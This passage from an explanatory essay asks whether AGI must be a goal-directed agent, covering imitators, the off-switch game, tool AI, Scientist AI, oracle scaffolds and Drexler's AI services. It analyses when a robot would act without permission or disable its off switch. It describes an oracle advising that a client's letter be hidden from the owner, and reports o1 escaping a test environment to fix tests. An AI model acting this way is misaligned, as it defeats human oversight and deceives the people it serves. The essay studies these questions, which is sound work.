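A commenter asked whether Shah was describing the finished network or a system that keeps learning from the person. Suppose the ferry company's marketing manager spends the recorded year marketing to tourists, then switches to commuters. A network that stopped learning at the end of that year would probably keep marketing to tourists, unless it had also learned to imitate whatever reasoning led her to switch. A system that kept learning from her would switch too. Shah agreed with this analysis and said he had meant something more like the system that keeps learning. His claim therefore depends on continued learning, which a company could neglect to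 maintain or drop to save money.

Shah also denied that the imitator would be as prone to instrumental subgoals as the human. If it had seen her acquire a resource, it would acquire that resource in the same way. If the resource was new to it, it might look for more evidence of what she would do before taking any. But this assumes that the system can be unsure about her wishes and can resolve the doubt by watching or asking. Shah admitted that the imitation learning of the time would just extrapolate somehow, so the system might acquire the new resource, leave it alone or burn it.

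### The off-switch game

Shah cited a model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) to support the idea that uncertainty weakens the urge to survive. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human. She knows what a particular action is worth to her, but the robot is unsure whether it would be good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

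Suppose the robot is considering cancelling a late ferry sailing. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this would benefit the company by $10,000 and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost the company $8,000. In thousands of dollars, its choices look like this:

| Robot's choice | Cancelling is good (60%) | Cancelling is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
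| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 3.2 more than acting at once, because the human prevents the loss the robot would risk by acting (0.4 × 8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

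The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that cancelling is good, waiting is worth only 0.08 more, or $80, so a delay that cost $100 would make it act without permission. Human error also reduces the advantage. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting in the original example is worth 6 − 9.2*e*, which falls below 2.8 once she is wrong more than about 35 per cent of the time. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure, waiting stops being worthwhile once she is wrong more than about 0.8 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the value of waiting still depends on the robot's confidence and the human's error rate. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler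 an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't.

A robot that is certain what the human wants has reason to wait only if she never makes a mistake. The result also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If it could learn her wishes in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide. Designers can't just make the robot extremely unsure about everything, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty makes the robot less useful when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a system that has to run a company.

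*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot the objective of maximising the human's utility, and this is the model's most important assumption. A robot that had a different objective would gain nothing from the human's judgement. The game therefore describes a goal-directed agent with a good reason to accept correction, and it gives less support to Shah's claim about imitators. The copy of the clerk queries 95 per cent of invoices and pays 5 per cent, but those probabilities describe her habits, and the copy won't ask which action she would prefer unless asking was also one of her habits.

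### Asking what a person would approve of

Wei Dai noticed that Shah's proposal resembled an earlier one by Christiano, the approval-directed agent. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the quantity to maximise is how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

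Suppose a hotel manager has forty empty rooms in February. A system that imitates her would offer her usual discount. An approval-directed system might suggest housing a touring orchestra, an idea she would never have had but would prefer to the discount after thinking it over. A system whose goal was to fill the rooms might do so by a method she couldn't understand or wouldn't accept.

Christiano thought approval might be useful because solving a task in a new way can be easier than imitating a person. Suppose a human demonstrator sometimes stacks a set of blocks quickly and sometimes drops them. A robot can stack them only slowly, but it can drop them exactly as a human does. By many measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to drop the blocks every time, but a person rating its actions would prefer that it stack them slowly. The LessWrong user Eli discusses a similar argument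 that in Go, imitating a great player well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, the system estimates a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse and assumes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system crosses. If he instead rates a detour at 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, the system takes the detour.

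Wei Dai considered seeking approval riskier than close imitation, because a system that searches for the highest rating may find an action that the person, or the system's estimate of the person, misjudges. Another critic imagined testing every possible action on a simulated overseer until one of the descriptions brainwashed the overseer. Christiano answered that the overseer should be smarter than whatever process generates the options. He relaxed this requirement slightly in an essay on Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and AI safety, where he wrote that it would be fine if people needed days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. He also acknowledged that imitators and approval-directed agents are both limited to the foresight of their users.

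The training method of Farquhar and colleagues is closely related, but it keeps a reward for immediate results. David Lindner said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that this reward is often zero for intermediate plans, so at those steps the system would learn from approval alone. In both designs, any long-term goals the system's behaviour serves are the person's, at least while the system estimates her approval accurately.

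### Matching the worker and beating her

A good imitator would satisfy a definition that requires only acceptable work, as Nilsson's does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that imitation can produce even acceptable work in jobs where people must learn new ideas. In the debate over *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject. A student who studied them for months would come to understand linear algebra because her brain would change, whereas the model's parameters would stay fixed. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on what the books contain.

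His critics reply that a model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write better ones. Nobody has run the experiment. Many jobs rarely require anything as new as linear algebra was to the student. A company could also retrain its system on fresh demonstrations, although it would have to keep paying somebody to provide them.

Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI must outperform people. Systems that imitate human workers could do so on speed and cost, but outperforming people on quality is harder. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that imitators that surpass people typically do it by working faster and smoothing out inconsistencies.

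Removing inconsistencies may help only a little. Suppose bookkeepers deal with 100 equally common kinds of entry. For 90 of them, 95 per cent of bookkeepers get the entry right. For the other 10, only 40 per cent do, because most bookkeepers make the same mistake. The average bookkeeper therefore gets 89.5 per cent of entries right. A system that always takes the most common action gets 90 per cent right, because it handles all the easier kinds correctly and all the harder kinds incorrectly.

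Another way to improve on people, Shah suggested, is to learn human reasoning and run it for longer than a human could. A copy that thinks fifty times as fast as a person could do almost a year of thinking about a decision due in a week. The extra thinking could make the decision much better, but mostly by letting the copy compare more plans and their consequences. The copy would then be doing more of the goal-directed reasoning that Wei Dai said it needed.

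*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes going beyond the people in the training data by predicting people who don't exist yet. A company might ask for the accounts that a bookkeeper with two hundred years' experience would produce. The results would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do.

Shah granted that goal-directed search has an advantage here, because it can find methods nobody has thought of. His example was move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first suspected a mistake, but the move was excellent. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. A perfect imitator of human players would therefore choose it about once in 10,000 such positions, and a system that always played the most common human move would never choose it. An approval-directed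 player could choose it only if its overseer would see, on reflection, why it was good.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, complicates the contrast. Its developers trained a network to predict the moves that the system's search selected, so the network imitated a player better than any human. Shah said that with the search turned off, the network would still beat an ordinary opponent, but that he wouldn't call it goal-directed then. Superhuman quality may therefore not require a search while the system is working, if a search already found the good moves during training.

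To do the same for a hotel manager's job, developers would need a search that finds better ways of running hotels, and the search would need a way to score them. A game of Go has a clear winner within hours and is easy to repeat, but a hotel's results take years to arrive. Shah raised the same difficulty about training a chief executive by trial and error.

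## A system that only answers questions

Researchers use the word "oracle" for a system that answers any question as well as the best expert in the field, but only when asked, and does nothing else. Unlike an imitator, which copies a worker's actions as well as her words, an oracle sends no emails, spends no money and never starts a conversation. If an oracle could do every job, AGI wouldn't have to act on the world except by giving answers.

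### Jobs that consist of answers

A system that only answers questions could do the core of a translator's, tax adviser's or radiologist's job on its own, as long as each request contained everything it needed. It could translate a contract into Portuguese, say whether a fishing boat is tax-deductible, or say what a scan shows. But most of these jobs also involve taking action. The radiologist telephones the ward when she sees a bleed on the brain, and the tax adviser spends January chasing clients for receipts. The system could write in its report that someone should telephone the ward immediately, but that won't help the patient if nobody opens the report until the evening.

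In other jobs, a person would have to carry out the answers. The oracle would do very little of a dishwasher's job, since it can explain how to stack a rack but the person still washes every plate. It is harder to say whether the oracle would be doing the lodging manager's job. A human manager who dictates every letter and has an assistant pay every bill is still doing the manager's job, so the oracle could be managing the hotel even if somebody else carries out its answers.

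It matters more who thinks of the questions, as in the law firm, where somebody still had to notice the deadlines. Suppose the hotel's owner hires somebody who knows nothing about hotels and tells him to keep asking the oracle "What should I do next?" and follow its answers. If the hotel does as well as before, the oracle is making the manager's decisions.

The oracle still might not count as doing the job. In the earlier hotel example, the manager earned $45 an hour for 40 hours, or $1,800 a week. Someone who follows the oracle's instructions for $15 an hour would earn $600 a week. Measured by pay, the oracle has taken over two-thirds of the job. By Nilsson's standard of complete automation, it has taken over none of it, because a person still works full time. OpenAI's Charter would probably exclude the oracle because it is not "highly autonomous", while Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*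 could accept it as a consultant.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that it assumed AGI would be an agent with a utility function. He argued that AGI could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into choosing a particular road.

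Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either one. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily display its best candidate answers with a score for each.

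He suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence involves scoring possible actions before taking any of them. If so, programmers could always leave out the last step, taking the action, and a tool should be the default picture of AGI. He also distinguished his tool from the oracles others had discussed, which were agents that their makers had either confined or designed to want to give helpful answers. He called it a category error to describe a tool as wanting anything.

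The first half of Karnofsky's program searches for an action that leads to a result, so it has some of the planning and consequentialism on Ngo's list. It could count as an optimiser under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. But it has no step that makes the result happen. Such a system could plausibly do the reasoning a manager needs without having long-term goals, though somebody else would have to do the rest of the manager's work.

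Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and collecting data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and tell people what else to collect and why. People could drop some of their reviews once experience showed that this was safe. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought this called for security measures to stop them, rather than a theory of how to give agents good goals. He may be right, but he is conceding that a workable tool wouldn't keep people from building agents.

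### Yudkowsky on the gap between a plan and an explanation

Yudkowsky called the proposed system a "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Most of his criticism concerns the seemingly harmless step in which the tool explains its plan to the user.

The full explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If a planning oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. So the system has to choose what to tell them. A programmer might make it choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. But the system would then model the user, predict how each explanation would change her beliefs, and select its output based on those consequences.

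Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter. A patient asks a system that only prints text for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will die soon whatever he does, and he kills himself. The disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing, so the answer was a success by the system's measure.

Karnofsky could reply that his tool displays its calculation in a fixed format and doesn't choose words for their effect. That works for Google Maps because anybody can read a map. For the cancer protein, a fixed format might produce ten thousand pages that nobody understands, and users would soon ask for something more helpful. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that restricting a system to answers isn't enough to keep it from having a goal, particularly when the answers are too difficult for people to check, but it doesn't show that an answering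 system must have one.

He also doubted that the calculation would be simple. Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and no system could examine every possible way to run a company. The system would have to use some shortcut to find good plans, so its plans would depend on which kinds were easiest for it to invent. He compared this to Rubik's Cube, where mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A system that did better than humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. He thought it would look much more like an agent on the inside than from the outside.

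Yudkowsky also argued that Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software was selective. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with. But a computer reallocates its memory and a car's stability control brakes individual wheels without asking the user first, because the drawbacks of seeking human approval in such cases outweigh the benefits.

The LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* adds that even an honest tool may recommend that it be used as an agent. A good plan makes use of the resources a person has, and the AI is one of the most useful. If someone asks how to run her hotel, the best answer may be to let the system send the emails, and although she can refuse, she would be turning down good advice.

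### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents outcompete tools for two reasons. The economic reason is that agents act without waiting for people.

He starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a share-trading system, better software can at most double its speed.

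The person also accounts for a larger share of the delay as the AI gets faster. Suppose the hotel's system takes 16 minutes to work out an answer and a person takes 4 minutes to read and approve it. Removing the person would save 20 per cent of the total time. If a later version answers in 1 minute and approval still takes 4, removing the person would save 80 per cent.

Gwern finds the same pattern for accuracy in advanced chess, where people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, that the opposing computer could exploit, and players contributed mainly by preparing openings. Someone who approves answers all day may also lose the skill needed to judge them,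 as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

Customers usually want the result rather than advice. A traveller, for example, wants to reach her destination, and she needs directions only until her car can drive itself. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

The ferry company has less need to act quickly than a share trader, but it still has to pay someone to read the answers, so agents have a cost advantage even in slow work. This is good evidence that companies will build agents, but not much evidence about whether an answering system could do the intellectual part of the work. Gwern's economic argument would apply even if the oracle's advice were perfect.

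*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that developers are trying to build agents because their users want them. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not anyone intends it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

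Ngo argues that economic pressure affects how AI systems are trained as well as which products are built. If several training methods could produce AGI, researchers would favour whichever produced the most agentic systems, because those would be the most useful. Even among systems that answer questions, he suggests, one that aims to help its users understand the world might be worth much more than one that only answers accurately. For example, a customer who asks for the cheapest Sunday flight to Lisbon would want to know that her conference there begins on Saturday. Ngo assumes that problems with controlling AI don't become serious until AGI is close. If misbehaving agents cost companies a lot of money before then, the pressure to build agents could weaken.

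### Choosing data and computation

Gwern also makes the more ambitious claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outperform them even at the tasks tools are built for. He argues that a system that chooses its own data and computation will learn more and give better answers.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. If it tests at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand tests before two are likely to bracket the answer that closely. If it tests at 50 degrees, then at 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the remaining range, it needs ten. In general, reaching an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε random examples but only about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones. The advantage is seldom so large in practice, but choosing examples often helps. For example, a program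 that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog.

A system can also choose how to use its computing time, for instance by working longer on the hard parts of a problem, and it can create experience that nobody has recorded. Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. He also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer, and can do better whenever some other action helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools equally intelligent.

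Gwern makes a strong case for the value of choice, but he uses "agent" very broadly. The rule that halves the temperature range fits in a few lines of code and stops when it has the answer, so it is task-level goal pursuit at most. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine closely doesn't make long-term plans. Gwern's examples show that better answers often require choices during learning and calculation, but not that a system that gives expert answers must pursue long-term goals, let alone have goals of its own.

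Karnofsky's reply about data also works better here than expected. If careful selection cuts the number of tests needed from a thousand to ten, a tool can recommend those ten to a technician, and a person can reasonably approve each one. Approving each trial is impractical when a system learns from millions of them, as AlphaGo did. But AlphaGo's trials took place inside a computer, so a developer could permit them without letting the system act anywhere else.

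Gwern's worry that a tool might contain a planner with dangerous aims is harder for defenders of tools to answer. He thought this was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could play the part of an agent. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but Wei Dai's point about imitators also applies to models that predict human writing.

### Scientist AI

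Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, designed what he calls Scientist AI in response to this worry. He launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as imagining "pure knowledge machines" with no goals for themselves, like a scientist who knows a great deal.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the current version of this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace unwanted goals to two sources. Training a system to imitate human text can give it human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for answers that people like can teach it to influence them. They call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and might not be able to detect from the system's answers.

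The first remedy in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is to change what the training data says. Suppose a maintenance company claimed in a brochure in March that a hotel's boiler is safe. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. In the new design, the data records who made the claim, where and when, so the system learns to distinguish, in the paper's words, "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". The data reserves plain factual statements for things such as direct measurements, completed calculations and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. If somebody in the data wrote "I must not let them switch me off", the system has to explain why a person would write that, instead of learning to write it.

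One component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that bear on a question. It might suggest that the company hasn't inspected the boiler since 2021. Another, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer at once or average over the Explainer's hypotheses, using the law of total probability:

P(*X*) = Σ P(*z*) · P(*X* | *z*),

where *X* is the statement in question and the sum covers alternative hypotheses *z*, exactly one of which is true. Suppose a delivery has a 10 per cent chance of arriving on time if the docks strike and a 90 per cent chance if they don't, and a strike is 20 per cent likely. The probability of arriving on time is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 74 per cent. A predictor that said 60 per cent when asked directly would be contradicting itself, and its answer would depend on how somebody phrased the question.

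The training method penalises such contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether today's frontier language models, which receive no such training, are already consistent in this way. Earlier research gives some reason for doubt, since it found that language models' judgements break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

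The main reason to expect the Predictor to have no goals is its training method, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant. Developers train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. If developers instead rewarded a system for forecasts of bank failures that came true, it might learn that confidently announcing a failure can start a run on the bank. If they trained it only on records up to 2020, its announcements could not change which banks had failed by then, so it could improve only by explaining the records better.

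Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. As a simplified example, if a disaster required it to be wrong about 20 safety questions, with an independent 10 per cent chance of error on each, the probability would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Errors with a common cause would be much more likely to occur together. The paper's proof doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it does assume that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training might produce. The paper supports this assumption by argument rather than by experiment.

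The design also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of specified harms, compared with saying nothing. If the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent without the answer and 1 per cent with it, the odds rise about tenfold, or by 2.3 on the logarithmic scale the paper uses. With a limit of 1 on that scale, the system would withhold the answer.

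Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest Predictor. They specify what the software that labels claims and facts must achieve, but they don't supply it. If a larger system needs agency, they place it in a separate scaffold whose code people can inspect. They also say their results don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent.

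In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help set up an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. LawZero (2026) said at the time that it was still developing Scientist AI and expected it to provide guardrails for other companies' models. Scientist AI was still being built in November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

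Scientist AI is a serious design for an expert question-answering system without goals, but it isn't yet a working system. Nobody has shown that the method can match the abilities of frontier models. This matters even for its intended use as a guardrail, because Bengio thinks a guardrail has to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors.

### The view from Google DeepMind

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, including artificial superintelligence (ASI), says that AGI doesn't in theory have to be agentic. High-level cognitive ability could exist without autonomous planning or the pursuit of long-term goals. The report's examples are oracles, Scientist AI and systems that optimise only for immediate rewards.

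The concession is notable because Legg and Hutter helped write the report, and their measure of intelligence concerns an agent's success in achieving goals. But Genewein and colleagues take AGI to mean roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They don't claim that a system without agency could do every job, which would include physical work such as washing a hotel's dishes.

They then predict that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents, because of economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. Elsewhere they note that human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, during and after training. Their argument is close to Gwern's economic claim, but it doesn't rely on his claim about intelligence.

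The passage ends its concession with the caveat that an oracle that keeps answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent, whose actions are its text outputs. Even if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world easier to predict and to steer users towards easy questions. For example, a system that forecasts a hotel's occupancy might advise the owner to let every room to one company for the year. Its forecasts would then be perfect, although the owner might have earned more from tourists.

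Bengio and colleagues designed their training method to remove this incentive. The Predictor's training depends on past data that its advice can't alter, so training doesn't reward it for making next year's occupancy predictable. This protection lasts only while developers keep the effects of the Predictor's answers out of training. A company that kept whichever version had made the most accurate forecasts after release would be selecting, perhaps unknowingly, for systems that make their forecasts come true.

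### One question, asked three times

A working oracle would also be easy to turn into part of an agent. Suppose a workshop has promised a hotel 200 oak chairs by 30 June. A programmer writes a scaffold that sends the oracle a record of events so far, with the question "What should be done next to deliver this order on time?" The scaffold carries out the answer by sending an email or making a bank payment, then adds the result to the record. It sends the whole record with each new question because the oracle stores nothing between questions.

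| Round | Oracle's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order oak from the usual mill | The mill can't deliver before July |
| 2 | Pay 12 per cent more at another mill | The oak arrives on 3 June, but the workshop's lathe breaks |
| 3 | Send the legs to a woodturner in the next town | The legs come back on 16 June, in time for assembly |

After three rounds, the whole arrangement has got past two obstacles that nobody listed in advance. If the first mill had delivered and a van had broken down instead, the answers would have been different but would still have led towards 200 chairs by 30 June. In Soares's behavioural sense, the arrangement wants to deliver the order. It pursues this goal over several weeks, and with a longer record and a larger question it could pursue a goal for years.

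The lasting goal is in the scaffold, as a line of text that the programmer can edit. If she changes the question to "What should be done next to cancel this order as cheaply as possible?", the same oracle will start helping to cancel it. So a whole system can pursue a long-term goal even if the part that does all the difficult thinking has no lasting goal. Showing that a model only answers questions therefore doesn't show that an AGI built around it isn't an agent. We also can't conclude that the oracle wants chairs just because the workshop's system overcomes obstacles.

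If the part were Bengio's Predictor, it could do even less. The scaffold might list several possible steps and query the Predictor for the probability of delivering on time after each. If the probabilities were 10 per cent for waiting, 85 per cent for the second mill and 60 per cent for buying second-hand oak, the scaffold would choose the second mill. A line of code that picks the largest number would make the decision, without a recommendation from the Predictor. This is Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting, with a program in place of the user.

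The oracle's lack of a lasting goal is an assumption of the example, though. The three answers don't confirm it, because an oracle with a hidden preference for the second mill would have given the same ones. Its lack of memory doesn't rule out such a preference either. The same network answers every time, so a preference built in by training would return in every round, just as someone who can't remember yesterday may still choose tea every morning. The workshop's delivery record would be almost no help in detecting such a preference, but researchers could vary the records while keeping the best answer the same, or examine the network's internal workings.

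An oracle with no preferences could also give the scaffold dangerous advice. Suppose that in the fourth round the hotel writes to say it may not need the chairs, and the workshop's owner would be happy to stop. The scaffold's question is still only how to deliver on time. An accurate answer might be to hide the hotel's letter from the owner, because she would cancel the order if she saw it. Protecting the task from interference is a common instrumental subgoal, and here it came from a correct answer to a badly worded question. A guardrail would catch it only if someone had listed deceiving the owner as a harm.

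## Drexler's comprehensive AI services: all the tasks done without a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Drexler (2019) concluded that AI could far surpass people at every task without being an agent. He proposed dividing the work among many specialised systems, rather than putting every question to one oracle as the workshop's scaffold did. Each system would finish a task and hand over the result.

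### How services could become comprehensive

Drexler started with the way engineers make AI systems, whereas many discussions of AGI start by imagining an artificial mind. Engineers do research, develop a product and set it to work on a task, such as translating contracts. He argued that if AI gradually automates every human task, it will also gradually automate AI development, because that consists of human tasks such as designing training methods, writing tests and finding out what customers want.

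The result would be a set of services that produce new services. Suppose an archive needs software that reads medieval Georgian handwriting, and none exists. One service would ask the archivists what they wanted, others would design and train the software, and another would test it before release. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and says "comprehensive" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Together the services could do any job somebody asked for, including jobs that don't exist yet, though no single service could do every job.

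Such services might supply an agent as one of their products. In the older picture, AGI is an agent that rewrites its own code and gets better at rewriting it, until it far exceeds human ability. Drexler objected that this agent would need all the abilities of an AI laboratory in addition to those its other tasks required. Keeping AI development separate from the products allows the same improvement, and people can test each product before they use it.

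Learning from pooled experience can also be faster. If 1,000 driverless cars each drive 100 miles a day, their manufacturer can collect data from 100,000 miles of driving daily, use it to train better software and send that software to every car. A car that learned only from its own trips would need almost three years to drive that far. The cars keep improving even though none of them has the goal of improving itself.

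Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compares AI services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines. He plays down the automation of AI research, describing it as an odd project that would be nobody's first choice. But this automation is central to Drexler's report, and defining AGI by jobs gives another reason to include it. Without services that develop new services, the collection would no longer cover every job once an employer invented a new one.

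### What makes a service bounded

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He says services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". For example, a translation service translates one contract into Portuguese within a minute, using a fixed amount of computing.

All three limits matter. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. That goal has a bounded result, because the game ends, but it sets no limit on the resources used. When resources and time are also limited, the usual instrumental subgoals stop being useful. For example, the translator can't produce a better contract in the next minute by buying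 a data centre or preventing its own replacement next year.

Developers can also penalise such behaviour during training. Suppose a translator earns 100 points for a correct contract and loses one point for each unit of computing it uses. A version that uses 10 units scores 90. A version that uses 40 more units to work out how to avoid being replaced scores 50, so training favours the first. Stronger training would then make the system *less* likely to plan beyond its task, just as engineers optimising a racing car remove the room for passengers.

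A system can have broad knowledge and still do only a bounded task. A translator might know a great deal about law, history and human psychology, and use all of it on one contract. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent system might have terrible goals, but it also allows for one with a very limited goal.

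This is only task-level goal pursuit, provided that developers really do set the limits, and calling a system a service doesn't set them. One of Drexler's own examples is the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included keeping people talking for as long as possible. A chatbot that is scored on whether its users return the next day has an incentive to influence what they do in the meantime, even though its owners sell conversation as a service.

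### Launching a medicine

"Cure cancer" is a standard example of a dangerous instruction. Soares warned that a superintelligent agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that it makes no sense to treat cancer research as a single task. It already consists of many kinds of work, including modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing rival proposals and deciding which projects to fund, and a different system could automate each.

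Consider one part of this work, the launch of a new migraine tablet, with invented figures:

| Service | Result it delivers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial design | A plan stating how many patients to treat, at what dose, and what to measure | 2 weeks, $50,000 |
| Data analysis | An estimate of the tablet's benefits and side effects | 1 week, $20,000 |
| Regulatory filing | A complete application for approval | 3 months, $1 million |
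| Manufacturing | 2 million tablets that pass inspection | 9 months, $8 million |
| Marketing | A campaign that informs doctors about the tablet | 6 months, $5 million |

Dividing the work among services removes one reason to bias the analysis. The data analysis service scores equally well for an accurate report whether the tablet works or fails. A single agent whose goal was to launch the tablet would have a reason to make the results look better than they were. Drexler makes a similar point about critics and reviewers, which are more useful when they don't share the goals of whoever made the proposal.

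The table leaves out three pieces of work, though. Somebody had to choose the aim, a migraine tablet rather than a malaria vaccine. Somebody also has to settle conflicts between services. Suppose the trial design service recommends 1,200 patients, half of whom would take the tablet, while the marketing service recommends 600 patients so that the company can launch six months earlier and gain $90 million in sales. If the tablet damages the liver of one patient in 500, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* treated patients is

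1 − (499/500)^*n*,

which is 45 per cent for the smaller trial (*n* = 300) and 70 per cent for the larger one (*n* = 600). Both services have done their tasks correctly. Neither task includes deciding how many millions of dollars a better chance of discovering liver damage is worth.

The third piece of work is noticing what's missing. No service in the table collects reports of side effects after the launch, so even if all five met their targets, the company might not learn about the liver damage until a newspaper reported it.

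#### If a person coordinates the services

A human product director could do all this. She would choose migraine, insist on the larger trial and notice in the second year that nobody had set up a phone line for reporting side effects. The AI services would do nearly all the work, measured in hours, and none of them would pursue a goal past its own deadline. But one job would still be left for a person, as at the ferry company.

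Drexler expects people to keep making such decisions. He concedes that the need for speed is a reason to hand "tactical" choices to AI systems, such as share trades or the launch of defensive missiles. Strategic choices leave more time, he argues, and any AI system that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from. In medicine, the law also requires human oversight of experiments on patients, so Drexler treats that oversight as part of the task.

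Like Barak and Edelman's argument about chief executives, this is a forecast about what leaders will want. On this view, AI *could* make the decisions, and a definition like Nilsson's requires only that ability.

#### If another service coordinates them

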